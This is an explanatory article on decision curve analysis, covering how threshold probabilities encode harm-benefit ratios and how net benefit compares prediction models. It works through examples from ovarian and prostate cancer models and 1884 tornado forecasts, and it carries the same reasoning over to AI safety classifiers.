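# Decision curve analysis and the elicitation of harm-benefit ratios, from clinical prediction to AI safety classifiers

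## What does a threshold probability say about the costs of errors?

Decision curve analysis is a method for judging whether a prediction model is worth using to make decisions. The medical statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), and researchers apply it mostly to models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a disease. The method requires a threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of disease at which a clinician or patient would go ahead with a treatment or a further test. This number comes from outside the data, and Vickers and Elkin took it as evidence of how the person weighs false positives against false negatives.

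Any classifier that triggers an action, in medicine or elsewhere, can make two kinds of error, which rarely do equal harm. Cancer surgery on a benign ovarian tumour exposes a woman to complications for no benefit, but she may die if a surgeon leaves a malignant tumour alone. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem with AI safety classifiers, which are models that flag or block the inputs, outputs or actions they score as dangerous. Blocking a student's harmless chemistry question is an annoyance, while letting through working instructions for a weapon could be a catastrophe. Data on the classifier's accuracy cannot determine how many blocked questions like this are as bad as one such leak. People have to make that judgement, and researchers call structured ways of getting it from them elicitation.

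### Predictions, errors and calibration

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "clinical prediction model" for a model that estimates the probability that a person has a disease or will develop one. Statisticians call the disease or outcome the event. One such model, ADNEX, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its inputs are the patient's age, the blood level of the marker CA125, the tumour's diameter and six other features, most of them visible on ultrasound.

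A probability leads to a decision only once someone sets a cut-off. Doctors then act on estimates at or above the cut-off, for instance by choosing more extensive surgery, and treat the other patients conservatively. If the estimate is the probability that a tumour is malignant, a woman with a malignant tumour is a true positive if her estimate reaches the cut-off and a false negative, or miss, if it does not. A woman with a benign tumour is a false positive, or false alarm, if her estimate reaches the cut-off and a true negative if it does not. Prevalence is the share of assessed cases in which the event is present. It was 49% in the data Van Calster and colleagues used, where 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour, but it can be far lower for dangerous requests to an AI system.

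Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the cut-off catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Both vary with the cut-off. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) reported both for ADNEX in another set of patients. A cut-off of 6% gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, while a cut-off of 50% gave 76% and 90%. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on the costs of each error. A cut-off chosen by habit or by a purely statistical criterion still implies a judgement about those costs, even if nobody considered them.

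Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them have it. A threshold is a probability, so it is of little use with a score that isn't calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this by dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients' ranking stays the same, but a man at 40% risk is told that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy he would otherwise have wanted.

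Classifiers outside medicine have the same weakness. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the computer scientist Charles Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and once very common type, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He also proved how a correct probability must change when the prevalence changes. Suppose a developer trains a safety classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, and it gives a request a 90% probability of being dangerous. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous in actual use, and both kinds otherwise look as they did in training, the correct probability is about 0.9%. A developer with a 10% threshold should therefore allow the request, but would block it if they used the uncorrected score.

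### Deriving the threshold from four utilities

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the link between a threshold and the harms of errors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. In a 1999 commentary, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list their model's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the physician must decide whether to give it while still uncertain of the diagnosis. A sick patient who goes untreated loses a finite benefit. A healthy patient who is treated bears a finite harm, such as a risk of complications. A sick patient who is treated bears that harm too, but also gets the benefit.

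The derivation needs a utility for each of the four outcomes, meaning a number for how good that outcome is for the patient. Write p for the probability of disease. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities it can lead to, each weighted by its probability:

Expected utility of acting = p × U(true positive) + (1 − p) × U(false positive)

Expected utility of not acting = p × U(false negative) + (1 − p) × U(true negative)

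de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, draw these as two straight lines against p. At the left edge, where the patient is certainly healthy, the line for not acting is the higher one. At the right edge, where the patient is certainly sick, the line for acting is higher. The lines therefore cross once, and the crossing point is the threshold probability, pt. At exactly this probability the two choices are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

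pt × [U(true positive) − U(false negative)] = (1 − pt) × [U(true negative) − U(false positive)]

The bracket on the left is what a sick patient gains from treatment, the benefit B. The bracket on the right is what a healthy patient loses by it, the harm H. Dividing through,

pt / (1 − pt) = H / B, and so pt = H / (H + B)

The left side, pt/(1 − pt), is the odds of disease at the threshold, where a person becomes willing to act. It equals the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. This is the harm-benefit ratio, which decision curve analysis uses as the weight on false positives when computing a model's net benefit. Its inverse, (1 − pt)/pt, is the cost ratio, the number of false positives that the person judges as bad as failing to act on one true case. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the harm-benefit ratio is one ninth and the cost ratio is 9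 to 1.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, not on their absolute sizes. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same result in one line by treating a patient whenever p times the profit from treating a sick person exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from treating a healthy one. A patient who finds both cancer and surgery twice as dreadful as her neighbour does will have the same threshold as her neighbour. Elkan reached this conclusion for machine learning too. Multiplying all four costs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all four, changes no decision, so only one free number matters for deciding. This makes elicitation much easier, since an interviewer can ask for one probability instead of four utilities. However, nobody can recover the sizes of H and B from the threshold alone. A threshold of 2% may come from someone who thinks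 the treatment nearly harmless or from someone who thinks the disease unusually terrible.

The formula also requires that H and B are both positive and that the four utilities do not depend on p. If treatment also benefited healthy people, the right policy would be to treat everyone, and no threshold would be needed. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) argue that doctors often violate the second condition without noticing. Take a patient who has had a blood clot and might stay on anticoagulants to prevent another. A recurrence is both the "disease" whose probability goes into the formula and the bad outcome measured by the utilities, so the calculation counts it twice. They propose taking the underlying condition as certain and computing a threshold for the risk of the outcome instead. If the patient weighs the harms of treatment and of the outcome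 equally, this threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction from treatment.

The same arithmetic applies to an example in the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, in which a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If the patient regards the two events as equally bad, the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack, because lowering that risk by a tenth removes one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. More effective treatments have lower thresholds, so if the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Thresholds are also lower for sicker patients, as de Rooij and colleagues point out for tuberculosis, because withholding treatment harms them more.

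### A worked example and the trouble with "how much worse is a miss?"

Wynants and colleagues roughly estimate the percentage of women who die or suffer severe morbidity under each of the four outcomes for ADNEX.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 15 (true positive) | 5 (false positive) |
| Do not operate | 95 (false negative) | 0 (true negative) |

The 95 reflects late diagnosis and treatment by surgeons without specialist training in cancer. The 5 is the complication rate when surgeons remove a benign tumour to check for cancer. The value for a detected cancer is still 15 because some women die despite early detection and because the surgery and chemotherapy cause harm. A true negative involves only an ultrasound scan, which is very safe.

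Operating on a malignant tumour lowers the cost from 95 to 15, so B is 80. Operating on a benign one raises it from 0 to 5, so H is 5. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, and the cost ratio is 80 to 5, or 16 to 1. For a woman whose risk is exactly 1 in 17, the expected cost of operating, (1 × 15 + 16 × 5)/17, equals the expected cost of leaving the tumour alone, 95/17, or about 5.6. At a risk of 10%, the expected cost is 6 with surgery and 9.5 without it. At 3%, it is 5.3 with surgery and about 2.9 without it.

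Suppose an interviewer asks a surgeon how many times worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly. The surgeon looks at the costs of the two errors in the table, 95 and 5, and answers 19, which converts to a threshold of 5%. That threshold is slightly too low, because at a risk of 5% the expected cost of operating is 5.5 and that of waiting is 4.75. The surgeon compared a missed cancer with perfect health, but the alternative for a woman with a malignant tumour is treatment, which has a cost of 15.

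The gap between 16 and 19 hardly matters for ADNEX, but it grows as the available action becomes less effective. If detected cancers cost 55 rather than 15, B would be 40, the cost ratio 8 to 1 and the threshold about 11%, yet comparing the errors directly would still give 19 to 1. The same could easily happen with an AI safety classifier. If a person whose request the classifier blocks can get most of the same help elsewhere, blocking prevents only part of the harm, and only that part belongs in B. An expert who counts all the harm from the attack will set the threshold too low.

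Published explanations of the threshold differ in whether they explicitly compare missing a case with catching it. Van Calster and colleagues do so, writing that at 10%, the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour, compared with not operating on it, is nine times the harm of unnecessary surgery. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues write more briefly that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) likewise compares the harm of missing a cancer with the harm of an unneeded procedure, and converts a ratio of 4 to a threshold of 20%. The last two wordings are correct if "the harm of missing" means the difference between missing a case and catching it. A statistician will probably read them that way, but a clinician or security expert who hears the question for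 the first time may well not.

Elkan warned about a related mistake, measuring costs from different starting points. His example is a dataset on German bank loans that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. He objected that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whatever the applicant would have done, so the two entries for refusals should be equal. He is right that the table is inconsistent as accounting, but this doesn't change the threshold. Refusing a defaulter still saves 5 and refusing a good payer still forgoes 1, so the threshold for refusal is 1 in 6 under either way of counting. B and H each compare two actions towards the same kind of person, so a starting point that differs only between defaulters and good payers cancels out. The surgeon's 19 to 1 is wrong because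 it uses different starting points for two actions towards the same patient.

Elkan's other example, credit card fraud, is closer to what a safety classifier does, because the action is to block something. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 for annoying the customer, plus its 2% margin. Refusing a fraudulent one saves the full amount, plus $20 because the refusal may prevent further fraud. For a $100 purchase, H is $22 and B is $120, so the threshold is about 15%. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold is about 4%, so the bank should refuse it even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate.

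### Converting between thresholds and ratios

| Threshold probability | Harm-benefit ratio | Cost ratio | Actions per true case at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 4 to 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 9 to 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 19 to 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 99 to 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 999 to 1 | 1,000 |

The last column is there because clinicians often think in those terms. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, imagine a urologist who would biopsy no more than 10 men to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the cost ratio is 9 to 1 and the weight on a false positive is one ninth. Confusing 9 with 10 makes little difference, and at a threshold of 1% the difference between 99 and 100 is negligible. The mistake matters more near the top of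 the table. Someone who would act on two people to find one true case regards the two errors as equally bad, so the ratio is 1 to 1, not 2 to 1.

The cost ratio also changes very unevenly with the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% raises the ratio from 1 to 1.5, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1%, a change of less than one percentage point, multiplies the ratio by about ten. Any threshold for a rare and catastrophic event will fall at this low end, where people must distinguish between probabilities that feel much the same.

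A cost ratio of 9 to 1 describes only the borderline patient, whose risk is exactly 10%. It does not forecast nine false alarms for each case found, because most patients above the cut-off have higher risks. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, 69% of the women whom ADNEX placed at or above 10% had cancer, which is fewer than one false positive for every two true positives. Likewise, a developer whose safety classifier raises one false alarm per real attack has not shown that he values the two equally, because his cost ratio is the number of false alarms he would accept per real attack among the least suspicious cases he still blocks.

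Authors also often invert the ratio. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices* (2020) correctly allows nine false positives per true positive at a threshold of 10%, but then labels the fraction 1/9 the "benefit-to-harm ratio". Taken literally, that label means an unneeded referral does nine times as much harm as a needed one does good, which would imply a threshold of 90%. *Identification of Pan-Cancer Prognostic Biomarkers Through Integration of Multi-Omics Data* (2020) describes the weight on false positives as the harm of forgoing treatment relative to the harm of unnecessary treatment, which is the inverse of the weight in its own formula. Vickers himself was imprecise in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), where a man with a threshold of 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, "that is, the ratio of harms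 is the odds". That ratio is 4 to 1, but the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) correctly labels the ratio as harm to benefit.

The formula is correct in all of these papers, so the inverted wording does not affect their results. The wording becomes dangerous when an investigator elicits a ratio from someone and has to decide which number goes on top in the formula. If a respondent considers missing a case nine times as bad as a false alarm, inverting the ratio gives a threshold of 90% instead of 10%. Investigators can catch this mistake by checking that the threshold is below 50% whenever missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

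## How does a decision curve judge a model?

A cost ratio lets an analyst put a model's correct and incorrect decisions on a single scale, which accuracy measures alone cannot do. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, imagine a new test with 10% higher specificity than the standard test but 5% lower sensitivity. Whether doctors should switch depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary treatment, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure. The area under the curve (AUC) has the same limitation. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, and nobody can say how high it must be to justify using the model.

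A full decision analysis accounts for harms, but it usually needs data that validation studies don't collect. For example, the main dataset of Vickers, Cronin and colleagues recorded blood markers and prostate biopsy results for 740 men, but not the harms of biopsies or of missed cancers. Vickers and Elkin therefore wanted a method that needed only the validation data and a range of plausible thresholds. In *Decision curve analysis*, they tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that these models help surgeons decide whether to remove the vesicles, a choice they must make before a pathologist can confirm the invasion. Leaving the tips in place helps to preserve continence, but the cancer may come back if it has reached the vesicles. The decision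 curves showed at which thresholds a model was useful, how large the benefit was and which of several models was best.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

The idea behind the method is much older and came out of a dispute over weather forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884 the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts.

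| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. By this measure, Finley's forecasts were worse than a strategy that would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

The philosopher Charles Peirce joined the debate the same year with a short paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which included a formula for the average profit per prediction. The formula adds up the profit from each true positive, subtracts the loss from each false positive, and divides by the number of predictions. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Dividing Peirce's average by the profit from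 one true positive gives net benefit, the measure that Vickers and Elkin proposed, so Rousson and Zumbrunn trace that measure back to Peirce's paper.

### The net benefit formula

Net benefit measures how much better a strategy is than acting on no one. Each true positive adds the benefit B, and each false positive subtracts the harm H. Adding these up over all N people assessed, then dividing by N and by B, leaves only the ratio H/B, which equals pt/(1 − pt):

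Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × pt / (1 − pt)

The formula has no term for misses because a missed patient is no worse off than if nobody had acted. Each miss still lowers net benefit because it means one fewer true positive.

A model is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than two default strategies, acting on no one and acting on everyone. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold pt. Acting on everyone has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × pt/(1 − pt), which equals the prevalence when the threshold is zero, falls to zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, and is negative at higher thresholds. The highest net benefit a model can have is the prevalence, which it would reach by finding every case with no false alarms.

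Finley's forecasts have a higher net benefit than always or never forecasting a tornado at every threshold from about 0.9% to 28%. If people would take shelter at a 10% risk of a tornado, his net benefit is (28 − 72/9)/2,803, or about 0.007. Never forecasting a tornado gives zero, and always forecasting one gives about −0.09. At a 50% threshold, where a false alarm counts as much as a hit, his 28 hits minus 72 false alarms give −44, which matches the 44 fewer correct forecasts he made than someone who never predicted a tornado.

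*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is a special case of net benefit in which false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Ranking classifiers by accuracy therefore assumes a harm ratio of 1 to 1, which few people would choose for tornadoes or cancer. Accuracy is still a common metric. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy.

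### Why one threshold does two jobs

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues set out the steps for drawing a decision curve:

1. Choose a threshold probability.
2. Count every patient whose predicted probability is at or above the threshold as positive.
3. Count the true positives and the false positives.
4. Calculate net benefit, weighting false positives by the odds at the threshold.
5. Repeat these steps over a range of thresholds.
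6. Do the same for every other model or test, and for acting on everyone.

The analyst then plots net benefit against the threshold. If a test gives only a positive or negative result, the analyst assigns a probability of 1 to positive results and 0 to negative ones. The same patients then count as positive at every threshold, and only the weight on false positives changes. For a continuous marker, the analyst first converts its level into a probability by logistic regression.

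The threshold determines both who counts as positive and how much a false positive weighs, because both express the same preference. Suppose a doctor has a threshold of 10%, so each false positive weighs one ninth as much as a true positive. Biopsying 100 men who each have an 8% risk finds 8 cancers and leads to 92 unnecessary biopsies, which changes the total by 8 − 92/9, or about −2.2 true positives. For 100 men with a 15% risk, the change is 15 − 85/9, or about +5.6, and for men at exactly 10% it is zero. If the predictions are calibrated, the doctor does best by biopsying everyone at or above 10%, since a higher cut-off would leave out worthwhile biopsies and a lower one would add biopsies that are not worthwhile.

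Many researchers nevertheless choose the cut-off by a purely statistical rule, often by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and which Peirce also proposed in 1884. This rule gives a point of sensitivity the same value as a point of specificity. Because sensitivity matters only for people with the disease and specificity only for people without it, the two are worth the same only if the threshold equals the prevalence. Rousson and Zumbrunn illustrate the problem with a model of deaths from coronary heart disease over 30 years in 4,658 participants of the Framingham Heart Study. About 30% of the participants died of the disease, and the Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 30.6%. This fixed cut-off worked well for people whose own threshold was close to it. For thresholds further away in either direction, its net benefit soon fell below that of treating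 everyone or treating no one.

### One hundred men and a marker

In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues use an invented study of a new blood marker for prostate cancer. It includes 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), who would all normally have a biopsy, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men, 22 with high-grade cancer and 50 without. If doctors biopsied only these 72, they would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss three high-grade cancers.

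The table gives the net benefit of each strategy in true positives per 100 men. The rows for 5% and 10% are from Vickers and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Biopsy all | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 10.7% | 8.3 to 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
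| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | −25.0 | −11.3 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 and using the marker scores 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so a urologist with this threshold should ignore the marker. A urologist willing to do 20 biopsies to find one cancer has even more reason to ignore it, because each missed cancer then counts as much as 19 unnecessary biopsies. If the ratio is 4 to 1 instead, the marker is clearly better.

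The two strategies are equally good when 25 − 75w = 22 − 50w, where w is the weight on a false positive. This gives w = 3/25, or 0.12, which corresponds to a threshold of 3/28, or about 11%. The marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers, so it is the better strategy only for someone who considers a missed cancer less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

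The number 3/28 is also the risk of high-grade cancer after a negative result, since three of the 28 men with a negative marker have it. That risk is about 11%, so a doctor who acts at 10% would biopsy these men anyway, and the marker cannot improve any of this doctor's decisions. Of the 72 men with a positive marker, 22 have cancer, a risk of about 31%. Someone with a threshold above 31% would not want a biopsy even after a positive result, so the best strategy at that threshold is to biopsy no one. The marker is therefore useful only for thresholds between about 11% and 31%, and few people would demand a risk as high as 31% before agreeing to a biopsy.

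A urologist could not have learned any of this from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33%. Vickers and colleagues compare the marker with a hypothetical statistical model that has an AUC of 0.822. The model has a higher net benefit than the marker and both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 20%, the range they consider reasonable for this decision. Urologists who disagree about the harm-benefit ratio within that range can therefore still agree to use the model, though they could not agree on the marker.

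### Reading the curve

At any threshold on the horizontal axis, the highest curve belongs to the best strategy for anyone with that threshold. Comparing a model's net benefit at two different thresholds is a mistake. Nearly all curves slope downwards, and the line for acting on everyone usually falls fastest, but this does not mean that the model predicts less well at higher thresholds. In the prostate example, biopsying everyone always finds 25 cancers and leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies. Its net benefit falls from 21.1 to 6.3 as the threshold rises only because each unnecessary biopsy is given more weight.

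The unit of net benefit is true positives per person assessed. The marker's net benefit of 16.4% at a threshold of 10% equals that of a strategy that biopsied 164 of every 1,000 men and found high-grade cancer in all of them. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give two ways to interpret a difference of 0.01 in net benefit between models. It is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 people with no more false positives, or to (1 − pt)/pt fewer false positives per 100 people with no more misses. At a threshold of 10%, that is nine fewer false positives per 100 people.

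If doctors currently act on everyone, the number of unnecessary interventions avoided is a more natural measure, and Vickers and colleagues recommend it in their 2019 guide. At a threshold of 20%, the marker's advantage over biopsying everyone is 3.25 true positives per 100 men. Multiplying by four converts this to a net reduction of 13 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men. The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, and each missed cancer offsets four avoided biopsies.

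This conversion matters a great deal at low thresholds, where important differences can be too small to see on an ordinary decision curve. At a threshold of 1%, a gap of 0.001 in net benefit is worth about 10 fewer false positives per 100 people. When Rousson and Zumbrunn compared two models of death from heart disease, the gap between the models was visible on the usual plot only for thresholds between about 20% and 50%. When they plotted net benefit in terms of correctly untreated people instead, the gap was visible from about 10%. The better model is the same on both plots.

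In principle, even a tiny advantage is a reason to prefer a strategy, leaving aside sampling error and the burden of using the model. Whether a model beats the default strategies can be more informative than the size of the difference. Vickers and colleagues cite a British study of two models that predict cardiovascular disease. QRISK, developed on British patients, had a higher net benefit than the long-established Framingham model. At one widely used cut-off, the Framingham model's net benefit was zero or negative, so British doctors using it at that cut-off would have done no better than by treating nobody.

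### Subtracting the harm of the test

The basic formula leaves out the cost and harm of obtaining the prediction. This is reasonable if the model uses information that doctors already have, but some models require an expensive scan or an invasive procedure for everyone assessed. Vickers and Elkin account for this by asking a second question: if the test were perfect, what is the largest number of people you would test to find one true case? The test harm is 1 divided by this number, and the analyst subtracts it from the model's net benefit at every threshold.

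The question assumes a perfect test to separate the burden of testing from the consequences of wrong results, which the formula already counts. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a model that requires magnetic resonance imaging. If an investigator would do at most about 30 scans to find one high-grade cancer, then the harm of 30 scans equals the benefit of finding one cancer, and the test harm is 1/30, or about 0.033.

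If the marker in the prostate example came from such a scan rather than a blood sample, its net benefit at a threshold of 20% would fall from 9.5 to about 6.2 per 100 men, slightly below the 6.3 for biopsying everyone. Using the marker would be the best strategy only at thresholds between about 20% and 27%, instead of between 11% and 31%. The result would depend on two elicited numbers, the threshold and the harm of the scan, and an error in the harm can matter as much as an error in the threshold.

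Analysts can also leave test harm out of the formula and judge it informally. In the 2019 guide's example of another invented prostate model, the question is whether preventing 39 biopsies justifies calculating the model for 100 patients. This is easy to answer if the model uses only routine data, but harder if every patient needs an invasive procedure.

### Regret, Brier curves and cost curves

Machine-learning researchers developed their own ways of comparing classifiers under unequal costs, and at any single threshold these lead to the same choice as net benefit. Flores and colleagues start from regret, which is the average cost of a classifier's errors compared with perfect prediction. They set the cost of a false positive to pt and the cost of a false negative to 1 − pt, which preserves the cost ratio:

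Regret = pt × (false positives / N) + (1 − pt) × (false negatives / N)

Net benefit = prevalence − regret / (1 − pt)

For the prostate marker at a threshold of 10%, regret is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.077. Dividing by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the prevalence of 0.25 gives 0.164, the same net benefit as before. Biopsying everyone has a lower regret, 0.075, and so a higher net benefit. Since the prevalence and the threshold are the same for every model in the comparison, the model with the lowest regret always has the highest net benefit.

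Cost curves plot this kind of loss against the relative harm of the two errors. In the original version, the analyst uses whichever cut-off gives the lowest loss at each point, which can make a model look better than it would perform in practice. In a variant called the Brier curve, the cut-off equals the threshold probability, as in decision curve analysis. Millard and colleagues prove that every decision curve corresponds to exactly one Brier curve. The loss on a Brier curve is twice the regret defined above, so the same model is best on both plots at any given threshold.

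Millard and colleagues suggest adding a line to decision curve plots showing the net benefit a model would have at each threshold if its scores were perfectly calibrated. The gap between this line and the model's own curve shows how much net benefit recalibration could add without any new predictors. In one of their simulations, this gap was large for thresholds between 10% and 60%.

The methods differ when an analyst wants one number for a whole range of thresholds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It equals the average height of the Brier curve, and so twice the average regret, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the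 clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, show that this can mislead by comparing two tests for a dangerous but easily treated condition that affects 20% of patients. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has these values reversed. Both have an AUC of 0.725. The specific test has the better Brier score, but at a threshold of 5% its net benefit is only 0.098, lower than both the sensitive test's 0.169 and the 0.158 from treating everyone.

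Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but argue that the problem is the range of thresholds, not the averaging. They derive a version of the Brier score that averages regret only over an interval the user chooses. They test it on models of breast cancer risk, where experts disagree on whether women should consider the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which they trained with a focus on the 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.042, against 0.026 for the others) but the lowest average regret between 1.66% and 3%.

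Averaging still requires an assumption about the sizes of harm and benefit, since a threshold gives only their ratio. On a decision curve, a true positive is worth 1 at every threshold. On a Brier curve, the weights on the two errors always add up to the same total, so a miss counts for less as the threshold rises. Millard and colleagues point out that neither convention necessarily fits a real case. Older men may have higher thresholds for a prostate biopsy because they have fewer years of life to gain and a higher risk of complications. An analyst who averaged net benefit over younger and older men would count a cancer found at 75 as equal to one found at 50. If one model has the highest curve at every relevant threshold, the analyst can choose it without averaging.

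## How is the range of thresholds chosen, and what goes wrong?

The best model is the one with the highest curve at every relevant threshold, so the choice of which thresholds are relevant can determine the result. The marker in the prostate example is worth using at a threshold of 20% but not at 10%. An investigator who looked only at thresholds from 15% to 30% would recommend it, while one who looked only at 5% to 10% would reject it.

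### Why a range replaces a single value

No single threshold suits everyone who uses a model. Patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer or an operation, and Wynants and colleagues add that circumstances differ too. The threshold for surgery is usually higher than the threshold for referral for a scan. Where waiting lists are long, a false positive also delays treatment for someone who needs it. Official thresholds also change. In 2013, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force later chose a higher threshold.

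A range is also easier to choose than a single threshold. In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues point out that investigators only need an idea of which thresholds would make sense, not the correct one. If one model has the highest net benefit across the range, it doesn't matter where in the range a particular patient's threshold falls. They argue that doctors who cannot name even a rough range have no use for the model, because they cannot compare its probabilities with anything.

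Wynants and colleagues suggest setting the range by asking for sensible upper and lower limits on how many false positives a person would tolerate to find one true case. For the ovarian cancer model ADNEX, their cost estimates imply a threshold of 6%, but a very cautious person might go down to 1%, and so tolerate 99 unnecessary operations per detected cancer. For severe illnesses, the upper end rarely exceeds 50%, because a higher threshold would mean that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

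### A urologist's reasons for 5% to 20%

The 2016 paper includes a urologist's statement as an example of how a doctor might justify a range of thresholds for prostate biopsy. The urologist does no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which puts the centre of the range at about 10%. Some colleagues are more aggressive and might biopsy at 6% or 7%.

The urologist gives two reasons for a minimum threshold of 5%. First, about 5% of 70-year-old men have high-grade prostate cancer, so a lower threshold would mean biopsying nearly every 70-year-old, which urologists do not do. Second, about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and a man's risk of cancer should be higher than his risk of infection before he has a biopsy. Older patients and those who dislike medical procedures might want a cancer risk of 15% before agreeing to a biopsy. The urologist cannot imagine many patients refusing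 one if their risk were above 20%, which is the risk for a man with a PSA level of 25 ng/mL, a level most doctors consider extremely high.

The argument about 70-year-olds is strong because it rests on what doctors already decline to do. The argument about infections is weaker because it compares the two risks directly, which treats an infection as being as bad as a delayed cancer diagnosis. On that assumption, the threshold would be 4%. Most people would probably consider a treatable infection less serious, which would lower the floor, but the pain and cost of a biopsy would raise it. The ceiling depends on a doctor's guess about what patients would refuse.

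Still, anyone who disagrees can see which step to dispute. For instance, a health economist could object that the urologist ignored the price of a biopsy and argue for a higher minimum threshold. The range also allows for moderate mistakes, since it covers harm ratios from 19 to 1 down to 4 to 1.

Vickers and colleagues do not think patients need to help set the range for a study, because a good range already allows for differences between them. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend discussing thresholds with both clinical experts and patient focus groups. Their advice is safer, because a doctor who misjudges what patients want could choose a range that leaves out many patients' thresholds without noticing.

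### Fixing the range before seeing the results

Riley and colleagues advise investigators to choose the thresholds before they analyse a model's usefulness. One of their examples, a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years, shows why. The model beats treating everyone only at thresholds above 38%, and it beats treating no one at thresholds up to 79%, so someone who looked at the curve first could easily persuade themselves that 40% to 75% was a natural range. Riley and colleagues plot all thresholds from 0 to 1 for illustration, but they say that a real study should use a narrower range agreed in advance.

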